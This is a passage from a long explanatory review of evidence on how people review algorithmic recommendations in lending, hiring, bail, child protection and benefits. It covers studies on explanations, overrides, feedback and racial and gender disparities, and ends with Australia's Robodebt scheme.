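When the explanation showed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards dividing the money equally. Altiorem reports this as a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. These participants overrode the recommendation that would have earned the lender the most money. A study that scored reviewers only on predicting repayment would count many of these overrides as mistakes, so a lender that wants its staff to catch discrimination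 has to measure that separately.

In a second experiment, Chan removed fairness from the decision and found that people also misjudge how useful an explanation is. The AI labelled a borrower high-risk, possibly because of a two-year employment gap. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. The explanation was now worth more, because if the gap had caused the label, they could safely discount the label. Yet the amount they were willing to pay for it fell by 25.6%.

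A recruiter can make the same mistake. Suppose she knows that an applicant took seven months off to care for a parent. To use this to correct the tool's score, she needs to know whether the gap lowered it, but she may feel that she already understands the case and not open the tool's explanation.

Chan's participants were working online for small sums, and a loan officer who earns a large commission or answers to a compliance department might behave differently. An employer could make the explanation impossible to skip, but Bansal's result suggests that reading it could also make reviewers more willing to accept bad advice.

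### Training, accountability and written reasons

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a general warning about discrimination did not steer staff towards the fairer tool. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss other measures, including education about bias, slower decisions, simpler tasks and testing people for susceptibility to bias before giving them the job. They also warn that such measures can overcorrect, leading reviewers to discount good advice and make new errors that harm the people affected.

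Teaching people one specific inference may work better. After Chan guided participants through the logic of the employment gap, the amount they would pay for the explanation rose by 23.7% instead of falling. The lesson was short, so it would cost an employer little. But this is one experiment, and people who would pay more for an explanation don't necessarily make better decisions with it.

There is more evidence for holding people accountable, though the effect depends largely on what they are accountable for. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which social accountability reduced automation bias, and suggests that this matters for decision-makers in the public eye, such as elected judges. Chan's loan officers were accountable through their bonus, which they lost if they made a bad loan, and this made them avoid inconvenient information. An agency that pays fraud investigators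 by the amount they recover could see a similar effect, because the investigators would have good reason to look at the risk score but little reason to ask why it was high.

Chan also let other people penalize the loan officers by taking some of their earnings. Officers who were paid based on loan repayment and had accepted biased recommendations lost 13.3% of their earnings, and the penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender affected the recommendations. An employer could apply this finding by recording whether reviewers open the explanation, though some would then open it without reading it.

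Requiring written reasons is another way to make reviewers answer for their decisions, but there is little direct evidence on whether it helps. The details of the rule probably matter a great deal. Suppose a recruiter reviews 300 recommendations, overrides 30, and needs two minutes to write each reason. If she has to explain only her overrides, she writes for an hour, and disagreeing takes her two minutes longer than agreeing. That discourages careless overrides but also useful ones. If she has to explain all 300 decisions, the rule no longer favours agreement, but the writing takes ten hours and she may start pasting in the same sentence. Requiring reasons for a random tenth of her decisions, chosen after she has made them, would take about an hour and wouldn't favour agreement.

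Research on time pressure is inconclusive, so it is unclear whether giving hurried reviewers more time per case would help. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies in which time pressure and complex tasks may have increased over-reliance, while *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the findings on time pressure as ambiguous and perhaps dependent on the task.

### Remedies with support from more than one study

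Asking reviewers to decide before they see the advice is among the best-supported ways to improve review. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this method, one of several "cognitive forcing" methods that make people stop and think, reduces over-reliance by making people less likely to accept wrong advice. The tiebreak method in *Beyond AI advice*, in which a person and an AI choose separately, also beat showing people the advice, but its gain in accuracy came from keeping more of the AI's right answers.

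Requiring reviewers to decide before they see the tool's output also has drawbacks. Zana Buçinca and colleagues, who tested cognitive forcing in 2021, found that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A recruiter who has to judge 300 applications before seeing any scores would need 25 hours at five minutes each, which removes much of the reason for buying the tool. Reviewers may also stick to their first judgment, as the evaluators at Lead for Ghana did even though GPT-4 alone screened better. The method is better suited to a tool that is often wrong than to one that usually outperforms its reviewers.

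The other promising remedy is to give people explanations and tell them whether their decisions were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. Only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. A typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

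When people had explanations but no feedback, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.31). When people had both explanations and feedback, the average effect was positive (g = 0.30), but its 95% interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. The evidence that these two groups of studies differed was stronger than the evidence that combinations beat the better of people or AI alone. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This makes sense if people use explanations to decide what to look for, then learn from feedback whether that helped.

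Berger and colleagues point out that no study in the collection varied feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. The positive figure also comes from only 24 measurements. Dell'Acqua's recruiters received feedback on 12 practice applications and still did much worse than the 85% accurate tool, so brief feedback without explanations may not be enough.

Feedback is also hard to provide outside a laboratory, because an employer rarely learns which rejections were wrong. The planted cases that Yin and colleagues proposed could provide some feedback if the employer told the recruiter the right answer after each one. For planted cases to make up 5% of the pile, the employer would need about 53 invented applications for every 1,000 real ones. Reading those 53 at five minutes each would take the recruiter more than four hours.

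## Records and interviews from firms that use hiring tools

In experiments, researchers usually show participants the advice, but recruiters at work can skip a tool's advice or rely on it for tasks that nobody has tested. Some firms keep records of what their recruiters did, and these cover far more decisions than any laboratory study. The records are harder to interpret, though, because firms seldom decide at random who uses the tool.

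### Gender balance at Jobindex

Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs at the Danish job portal Jobindex over 27 months, starting in April 2023. For 37,070 of these jobs, recruiters checked the tool's list of candidates before doing their own search, and for the other 21,695 they skipped the list. Recruiters contacted candidates about 1.35 million times in all.

The study measures gender balance with the conditional demographic parity ratio, which divides the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men. If the database held equal numbers of women and men, and recruiters contacted 81 women for every 100 men, the ratio would be 0.81. It is calculated like the impact ratio, except that the women's rate is always the numerator, so the result can be higher than 1.

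The tool lists 100 candidates for each job. Kaya and Bogers took its "top picks" from the top of that list, choosing as many people as the recruiter actually contacted. These are the people the software would have contacted by itself.

| Candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Tool's top picks, all jobs | 0.699 |
| Tool's top picks, jobs where recruiters checked the list | 0.710 |
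| Contacted, recruiter skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted, recruiter checked the list | 0.854 |
| – chosen from the list | 0.791 |
| – found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the tool together produce the fairest lists, and that the combination is "more than the sum of its parts". In the table, the mean is 0.041 higher when the list is checked than when it isn't (0.854 − 0.813). The paper's text gives this gain as 0.063, which looks like a slip because it is the difference between 0.876 and 0.813.

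Even the gain of 0.041 may have little to do with the tool, because recruiters chose which jobs to check its list for, often based on the industry and how hard the job looked. The tool's top picks had a ratio of 0.710 in the checked jobs and 0.699 across all jobs. Since 63% of the jobs were checked, the ratio in the unchecked jobs must have been about 0.68. The software made every list before the recruiter decided whether to look at it, so this gap of 0.03 comes from the jobs themselves. The same calculation for all 100 candidates on each list gives a gap of about 0.046. These figures are rough because the published means are monthly averages, but they suggest that recruiters tended to check the list for jobs where a balanced selection was already easier.

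Comparisons within the checked jobs avoid this problem. The candidates recruiters chose from the list had a ratio of 0.791, compared with 0.710 for the tool's top picks in the same jobs, so the recruiters corrected only part of the imbalance. The group they chose from the list was still less balanced than the group they later found themselves, which fits the laboratory finding that a tool's bias carries over into reviewers' choices.

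The high ratio for the later searches (0.876) is harder to explain. Kaya and Bogers suggest that looking at the recommendations influenced or inspired the recruiters. The ratio could also be high partly because the recruiters had already contacted the most suitable men on a list that favours men, so more of the suitable people left to find were women.

It is also unclear how recruiters balanced their choices, since Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and gender. Kaya and Bogers think recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, consciously or not, but also suspect that the model learned to favour men from the years when recruiters still saw names and photos. If so, a recruiter who chose purely on skills and experience would undo some of the bias without trying. An employer whose reviewers see every applicant's name can't assume that its own reviewers would do the same.

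### What the Jobindex ratios leave out

The ratio in the main results compares recruiters' choices with every CV that was online at the time, so it is not conditional on qualifications, despite its name. If Jobindex had many vacancies for electricians and few for nurses, the ratio would fall below 1 even if recruiters treated men and women in each trade the same.

Kaya and Bogers also compared candidates within each of 87 job categories. Women had the higher contact rate in only 13, including executive management, where they were contacted at 1.39 times the rate of men. The figure was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 in childcare, where women have 64% of the CVs. The mix of vacancies therefore can't be the whole explanation. But these comparisons don't establish discrimination, because two people in the same category may differ in qualifications or in where they are willing to work.

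The researchers had no gender for about 23% of the CVs and inferred it from first names for another 36%, but the trends were the same when they used only self-reported gender. Of the two researchers, only Kaya, who works for Jobindex, had access to the data. Jobindex also doesn't know whom its clients hired. The closest measure of quality is whether candidates replied that they were interested, which they did about 15% of the time. Jobs with a more balanced set of candidates did not get fewer positive replies, but a candidate's interest in a job is weak evidence of how well she would do it.

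### Managers who overrode a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) uses records of who was hired and how long they stayed, which Jobindex lacks. It covers 15 firms that hired people for simple service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The firms introduced an online test of technical skills, personality and reasoning. An algorithm based on the performance of earlier workers rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged hiring managers to use these ratings but let them hire anyone they liked.

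After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer. This matters because half the workers in these jobs leave within 99 days, and the first weeks are paid training. Hoffman and his co-authors then examined whether managers got better results by overruling the test.

The study counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while a higher-rated applicant in the same pool was not hired. Suppose six green applicants and four lower-rated yellow applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. The yellow hire counts as four exceptions because four greens were not hired. The most exceptions she could have made is 18, by hiring three yellows and none of the six greens. Her exception rate is therefore 4/18, or 22%, which is also the average in the study.

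Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who went against the test more often hired workers who left sooner. If managers made these exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have made better hires. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points), her hires' tenure was 6% to 7% shorter, or about a week less for a worker who would otherwise stay 99 days. Introducing the test also lengthened tenure less at sites where managers made more exceptions.

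This was not an experiment, and the firms' data did not include job offers. If a green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, the records look as if she had overridden the test. The pattern still held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely to happen.

They also looked at applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens who had lost out to a red applicant stayed 14% longer than the red, and yellows stayed 12% longer. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate is imprecise. They found no sign that managers were giving up tenure to get faster workers, though hourly output was on record for only a quarter of hires.

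The results are averages across managers, so some managers may have made good decisions when they overrode the test. The managers usually did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. In more complex jobs, a manager's own knowledge of an applicant could be more useful.

### How both results can be true

The Jobindex study measures gender balance and seems to favour human judgment, while *Discretion in Hiring* measures tenure and seems to count against it. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply for 20 jobs, and a tool recommends 12 men and 8 women, a female-to-male ratio of 0.67. A manager replaces two of the men with two women, which raises the ratio to 1. If those women stay for 80 days and the men would have stayed for 100, she has improved the gender balance but shortened tenure. If the women stay for 120 days, she has improved both.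 The Jobindex study could not distinguish these outcomes because it has no data on tenure. The measure in *Discretion in Hiring* could, but it would not count the improvement in gender balance.

The tools were also built from different records. Jobindex trained its model on how candidates responded when recruiters contacted them, whereas the test drew on how workers had performed in the job. Managers have a harder time improving on a tool that already predicts the result their employer wants.

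The stakes for the reviewer also differ. A Jobindex recruiter typically contacts 21 people per job, so a poor choice usually results in one unanswered message. A manager who hires the wrong person for a call-centre job has to train a replacement a few weeks later. To find out whether its reviewers help, an employer would have to track both gender balance and job outcomes for the same decisions.

### AI interviews with human decisions

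Field experiments can separate the effect of a tool from the choice to use it. The largest, by Jabarian and Henkel, compared human and AI interviewers for call-centre jobs in the Philippines. Recruiters made every hiring decision. The table leaves out applicants who could choose their interviewer.

| Outcome | Human interviewer (13,557 applicants) | AI interviewer (40,103 applicants) |
|---|---|---|
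| Received an offer | 1,179 (8.70%) | 3,904 (9.73%) |
| Started the job | 763 (5.63%) | 2,653 (6.62%) |
| Still employed after a month | 626 (4.62%) | 2,172 (5.42%) |

Jabarian and Henkel report a 17% increase in one-month retention, measured as a share of all applicants. Of the people who started work, 82% were still there after a month in both the AI-interview group and the comparison group. The AI interviews therefore led to more hires, which is useful to a firm with many vacancies, but those hires were no less likely to quit within the month. The 2026 version of the study also reports that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

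A likely reason for the extra offers is that the AI agent asked more of the questions on the firm's list. Half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. The recruiters gave AI-interviewed applicants higher interview scores but relied less on those scores and more on a language test. They seem to have been somewhat cautious about the new information, but the firm still hired more people.

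However, the experiment changed both who conducted the interview and whether the interviewer made the decision. In the human group, the same recruiter did both jobs, while in the AI group, the recruiter judged a conversation she had not taken part in. Some of the effect might come from separating the two jobs, which a firm could do without AI by having one recruiter interview and another decide. Software didn't make the decision in any group, so the results don't show what the recruiters' judgment added.

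According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI-led interviews. About 7% of AI interviews had technical problems, and another 5% ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* notes that the study covers one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study ended.

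Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, tested more directly what a recruiter gains from an AI's assessment. They worked with micro1, a recruitment platform that employs two of the researchers. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for junior technology jobs completed an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes. Some recruiters drew up shortlists after seeing only each applicant's résumé and an automated résumé score. Others also saw a report with the AI's ratings of each applicant's skills. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone on the shortlists without knowing which recruiter had chosen whom.

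People shortlisted with the report passed the final interview 46% of the time, compared with 29% for those shortlisted without it. The difference of 17.5 percentage points is based on only 140 people, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 34 points. In the second experiment, the platform required one group of applicants for a real vacancy, but not another, to take an AI interview. The pass rates work out to 19 of 35 people shortlisted in the AI group and 12 of 35 in the other, a difference that could well be due to chance (p ≈ 0.15). Aka and colleagues have no data on retention or job performance, so a "better" candidate here is one more likely to pass another interview.

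These recruiters used the AI's information, while the evaluators in the Ghanaian experiment by Awuah et al. disregarded what the AI gave them. This may be because the micro1 report told recruiters something they couldn't see in a résumé, whereas the Ghanaian evaluators had already scored the same written answers as the AI. About 21% of the applicants who completed the interview in the second experiment had listed a required skill in which the AI found no ability. An outside developer who checked a sample of 60 transcripts agreed with 96% of the AI's judgments about whether applicants had the skills.

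The second experiment also shows that recruiters may do little of the selection. The platform invited 25,536 applicants to the AI interview, and 75% did not complete it. The software passed 287 of those who did. Recruiters could shortlist anyone, but they concentrated on the people who had passed, and they chose 35. If they had chosen only from that group, the interview requirement and the software would have removed 25,249 people and the recruiters 252. Bommasani and colleagues likewise think it unlikely that anyone looked at applicants the pymetrics games did not recommend.

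None of these experiments follows hires long enough to measure their job performance over a year. *AI Integration in Hiring* (Ali et al., 2026) describes a trial, registered in August 2026, that may help. An AI tool will assess CVs before recruiters make the final review, and the researchers plan to measure employee quality as well as who is selected.

### Recruiters who feel in control

Records and experiments show what recruiters did but not how they understood it. Between September and December 2025, Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI in hiring. Almost all believed that they made the decisions themselves. "I'm the deciding factor, right?" one said. Another said his firm did not use AI for "real decisions" in hiring.

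Their descriptions of their work often contradicted this. One recruiter moves the 15% of applicants that an AI agent approves to interviews "almost blindly." She said she still felt in control because she was responsible and the bot did only what she told it. She could reverse its rejections, but only if she looked at the other 85%.

Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" because it often shapes a decision before anyone makes it. The software drafts the job criteria, interview questions and scoring rubric, then summarises the answers. A recruiter who scores every candidate herself may therefore be applying standards that nobody at the firm chose. One manager said his team used an AI-written rubric without checking it. The seventh item should not have been there, but his staff noticed only when they wondered whether they should have asked candidates about it, and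 by then it had distorted the rankings.

This kind of influence is hard to catch by case review, because there is no recommendation to override and each score can be a fair application of the rubric. Someone has to check the rubric before the first interview. That check is a form of system oversight, though it may take only ten minutes.

### Pressure to adopt, lost skills and small gains

Many of the recruiters had not freely chosen to use these tools. One said her company had made using AI a corporate goal for the following year, and another said "the company is asking us to use it". Some feared falling behind colleagues or competitors. These pressures make recruiters a less independent check on the tools, because a recruiter whose manager wants her to use AI more has a reason not to report that it works badly.

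Applicants' use of AI added to the pressure. Recruiters said they now receive more irrelevant applications, along with résumés that match the job description suspiciously closely. One recruiter treats words in bold type as a warning sign. Several responded by relying more on gut instinct, "vibe checks" and their sense of who would fit the company's culture. Surati and colleagues warn that this could bring back the prejudices that recruiters hoped AI would remove. If software does the routine comparison of skills with requirements, recruiters are left with the part of the judgment that is hardest to explain or check.

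Some recruiters also worried about losing skills. A junior recruiter said she was trying to rely less on ChatGPT because she didn't want to be unable to work without it. Another, who uses it to write technical screening questions, said she was "just reading from a prompter". She thought she would learn more from proper training, but said AI helped her understand the jobs she was filling. A third had learned to write Excel formulas with ChatGPT's help. The losses matter more for oversight than the gains, because a recruiter who has never learned to assess programmers has little basis for disagreeing with a tool's assessment of them.

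Recruiters gave mixed reports of the benefits. One said that AI saved "60% of your day". Others spent the time they saved on writing prompts, correcting poor output or working out whether an applicant was real. One of them said that no company she knew of had seen a large increase in placements, and she blamed AI for higher staff turnover.

Interviews like these are good evidence that a practice exists and of how people justify it. Recruiters' admissions that they rely heavily on AI are especially believable, because those who want to look responsible have reason to play this down. The contradiction is also a finding when someone says in the same interview that she is in control and that she approves candidates almost blindly.

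Twenty-two interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Surati and colleagues contacted 560 people to find most of their participants, and accepted only those who used generative AI. Three participants withheld details because of company policy. People also cannot reliably report effects they cannot observe. A recruiter may feel that she is losing her skills, but nobody tested her skills before and after she started using AI. She may also blame AI for turnover that low pay caused.

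Employers could check some of these accounts against their software logs. The logs could show how often anyone opens the transcript behind a summary, how many lines of an AI-written rubric recruiters change, and how long they spend on applicants the tool rejected. To measure recruiters' skills, an employer could have them assess a few applications each month without the tool and compare the results over a year.

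## Public decisions on record: courts, child protection and benefits

Some courts unintentionally assign cases to judges almost at random, which makes their records easier to interpret than employers' records. In a large mid-Atlantic US city, the judge on shift hears incoming bail cases and decides whether to release each defendant before trial. Similar defendants therefore reach different judges, so researchers can compare how the judges respond to a tool's advice and what happens afterwards.

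### Bail judges who override a risk score

The city's tool scores the chance that a defendant will miss court or face a new arrest, and recommends release or detention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including about 12% of those to release and more than half of those to detain.

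To find out whether these overrides helped, the researchers had to separate skill from leniency, because a judge who releases more people will see more of them miss court even if she chooses well. They therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they compared her results with those expected from releasing the 80% whom the tool scored as safest. She had detained some of those people, so the researchers estimated how they would have behaved from the results of similar defendants whom other judges had released.

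On average, the judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the tool's would have at the same release rates, an increase of about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and most made overrides no better than random. The remaining 10% did better.

The good and bad judges overrode the tool at similar rates. Suppose two judges each override 180 of 1,000 recommendations, or 18%. The first is right 110 times and wrong 70 times, for a net gain of 40 correct decisions. The second is right 60 times and wrong 120 times, for a net loss of 60.

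The two groups differed mainly in how they used information that the tool left out, such as notes from the pretrial officer. Weaker judges were too suspicious of out-of-state addresses and paid too little attention to warnings such as a threat to a victim. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a violent offence while on release. In a survey, they put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, drug use and money. The groups did not differ in years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

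These judges usually decide from a written report before a hearing that lasts less than five minutes. A judge who questioned defendants properly might learn more, so the result is weaker evidence about careful review than about such quick review.

Public pressure can change the override rate without improving decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behavior soon returned to normal, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

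### A judge who sees the score half the time

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, and the A2J Lab, a research group at Harvard Law School, ran a randomised trial of a risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment. They made the tool available in a random half of first bail hearings. It uses age and criminal history to recommend either cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020), found that showing the tool had little overall effect on decisions.

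*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses interim data on 1,891 cases. The software produced a recommendation even when the judge couldn't see it, so the figures show how often the judge's decisions differed from recommendations the judge hadn't seen.

| Tool's recommendation | Judge disagreed, recommendation hidden | Judge disagreed, recommendation shown |
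|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Cash bail | 195 of 344 (56.7%) | 162 of 335 (48.4%) |
| All cases | 284 of 943 (30.1%) | 232 of 948 (24.5%) |

The judge agreed with the tool's recommendation 70% of the time without seeing it, and showing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. An agency that looked only at the last column would wrongly conclude that the judge followed the tool about three-quarters of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, give 70% as the rate at which judges followed the recommendations they saw, but in Ben-Michael and colleagues' table it is the rate of agreement in hearings where the judge did not see them.

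Seeing the tool's recommendation did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have behaved well without bail. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and it was also too harsh.

This study and the one from the mid-Atlantic city, where the tool beat most judges, measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested how well the tool ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's recommendations as issued, including its threshold for cash bail. A tool can rank people well and still set that threshold too low. The Wisconsin judge may also have been unusually good, which a trial with one judge can't rule out.

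A newer randomised trial of the same tool, in Utah, could help show what information judges have that the software lacks. According to *Triage Score* (2026), the researchers in that trial can see all the information available to judges when they decide, including affidavits that set out the grounds for arrest.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and find no sign that judges rely too much on the tools. They contrast this with a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which an algorithm that replaced judges could have reduced crime by up to 24.7%. The simulated gain depends on following the algorithm, which judges often don't do.

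### Kentucky's recommendations and the racial gap

Judges can depart widely from a tool's recommendations, as they did in Kentucky. In 2011 the state began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk scores. The release rate for these defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed the tool every time, according to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018).

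The recommendation did influence judges, however. Judges already had access to the risk levels before the reform, which let Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. For defendants just below the cut-off for high risk, the recommendation alone raised the share who avoided money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, from a base of 16%. Albright suggests that it protected judges from blame, because they could point out that they had followed the state's advice if a released defendant committed a crime.

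The reform benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. In an earlier version of the paper (Albright, 2024), it raised the share who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points among white defendants with low or moderate scores and by 9.4 points among Black defendants with such scores. If judges had followed every recommendation, Black defendants overall would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because their scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points. The 2025 version leaves out this analysis.

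Most of the difference came from which judges followed the advice. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to it, and once Albright allowed for differences between judges, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Suppose a rural judge and a city judge each see 100 defendants, of whom five are Black in the rural court and 40 in the city court. The rural judge follows the advice for 60% of defendants and the city judge for 40%, and each does so at the same rate for Black and white defendants. Across the two courts, 52% of white defendants and 42% of Black defendants benefit from the advice.

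Only a comparison between courts would reveal this gap. The gap also complicates the reliance on judges' discretion in *Loomis*, because in Kentucky that discretion widened it. Green notes that Indiana's Supreme Court had already relied on judges' discretion in 2010, when it accepted risk scores in sentencing.

### Allegheny County's miscalculated scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child protection hotline a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20. Call workers decide whether to send an investigator. If the predicted risk that a child will enter foster care is high enough, the screen labels the investigation "mandatory", though a worker can decline it with a supervisor's approval.

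The software then malfunctioned. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. This later let De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova study how workers responded to wrong scores, which no agency could ethically have tested on purpose. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, they recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

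Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the screen labelled mandatory and overrode the label in the other 34%. When the label was a mistake, they overrode it 43% of the time. They did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. Later events suggest that their concern was justified. After investigators visited, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families with understated scores, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

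This is some of the best evidence that reviewers can correct a tool's errors in real work, but it does not show that the workers noticed any errors. Someone who ignored the score and read the family's file would also investigate more of the families whose scores were too low. But workers did not ignore the tool altogether. Among the cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards. Workers seem to have given the score some weight, but less than they gave the file.

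Unlike many reviewers, the workers could look up the county's original records, which the fault had not affected, and had learned to do the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later would do as well. Even with these advantages, the workers investigated 57% of the families that the software had wrongly labelled mandatory, though what the caller said may have justified some of those investigations.

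### What happened to the racial gap in Allegheny

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that Allegheny's workers reduced racial disparities in the tool's decisions. The county then sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). The table gives the share of reported children whom the county investigated, or would have investigated, in cases where workers had a choice.

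| Who decided | Black children | White children | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding held, since workers using the tool made decisions with a much smaller disparity than the tool alone would have produced. They usefully kept that extra disparity out of the county's decisions, but the disparity in their decisions barely changed when the county introduced the tool.

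The simulated comparison also puts the tool at a disadvantage because it assumes that the county would investigate every child with a high score, or 58% of all the children. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that the agency already investigates as many cases as its resources allow, so a real automated system would need a higher cut-off, which could make the gap larger or smaller.

The corrected data reversed another result. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than the workers (51.0% against 46.5%), but in the new one the workers were more accurate (50.4% against 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude which is more accurate. They point out that workers aren't trying to predict the same thing as the tool. A worker may judge that a child faces a high long-term risk of foster care but that another visit this week would achieve nothing.

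### A trial that measured injuries to children

If workers and the tool have different aims, it makes more sense to measure whether children are safer than whether workers agree with the tool. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, measured child safety in 4,681 cases in another American county. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care, and they did so in at least 73% of those decisions.

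The researchers then linked the cases to hospital records. Among children whose teams had access to the score, hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower than in the control group. These teams sent investigators more often to children who were at risk of harm and less often to those who were doing well, without investigating more families or more children with high scores.

An override log would not have shown this effect, because the teams investigated high-scoring children about equally often with or without the score. A manager who measured success by agreement would have concluded that the tool had no effect. The teams' notes suggest that the tool worked by changing what they talked about. With the family's history already summarised in a number, they spent more of the discussion on whether something had changed at home.

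Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have done by itself. This estimate is less certain than the fall in injuries, because no group of families had their cases decided by the algorithm alone. Teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk Black children, but the results on race are weaker still because only 4% of the children in the study were Black.

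It may have helped that workers had information from the caller that the algorithm lacked, decided as a group, and were free to disagree, unlike a clerk who handles a queue of claimants alone and has none of these advantages.

### Poland's unemployment profiles

In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk interviewed the claimant and entered the answers, and software calculated the profile. The third profile was for people considered furthest from work, who could get very little of the usual training or job support. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. It attributed this to lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the calculation was objective.

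Such a low rate is more informative than a moderate one because it limits how many errors review can correct. If clerks change fewer than 1% of profiles and the software misclassifies one claimant in ten, they correct less than a tenth of its mistakes. A low override rate is harmless if the tool is nearly always right. A high rate allows more corrections, but as the bail judges show, it doesn't mean the overrides are good.

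Even the Polish figure may miss some disagreement, because clerks typed in the answers. A clerk who wanted to help a claimant could record an answer more favourably and get a different profile without overriding anything. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme's legal basis in 2018, and the government abandoned it in 2019.

The reviewers' position probably explains much of the contrast with the courts. American bail judges have legal independence and expect to use it, while Polish clerks had to answer to a supervisor for each change. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's finding that judges don't rely too much on risk scores is therefore poor evidence about the people who process benefits.

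### Robodebt and MiDAS, where software decided first

Some benefit agencies automated work that clerks had done. Under a scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the Australian government demanded repayments from people whose reported earnings did not match their tax records. Previously, an officer investigated mismatches and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, software sent people requests to explain the difference. If they did not provide enough evidence, it divided their annual income equally among the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

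Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She truthfully reported no earnings while on benefits. The software spread her A$26,000 evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$13,000 of income while claiming benefits.

In most cases nobody had to review the debt before the notice went out, and nobody did. Staff could later correct a debt if the person produced old payslips, but they couldn't change the averaging rule. Under the scheme, the government unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

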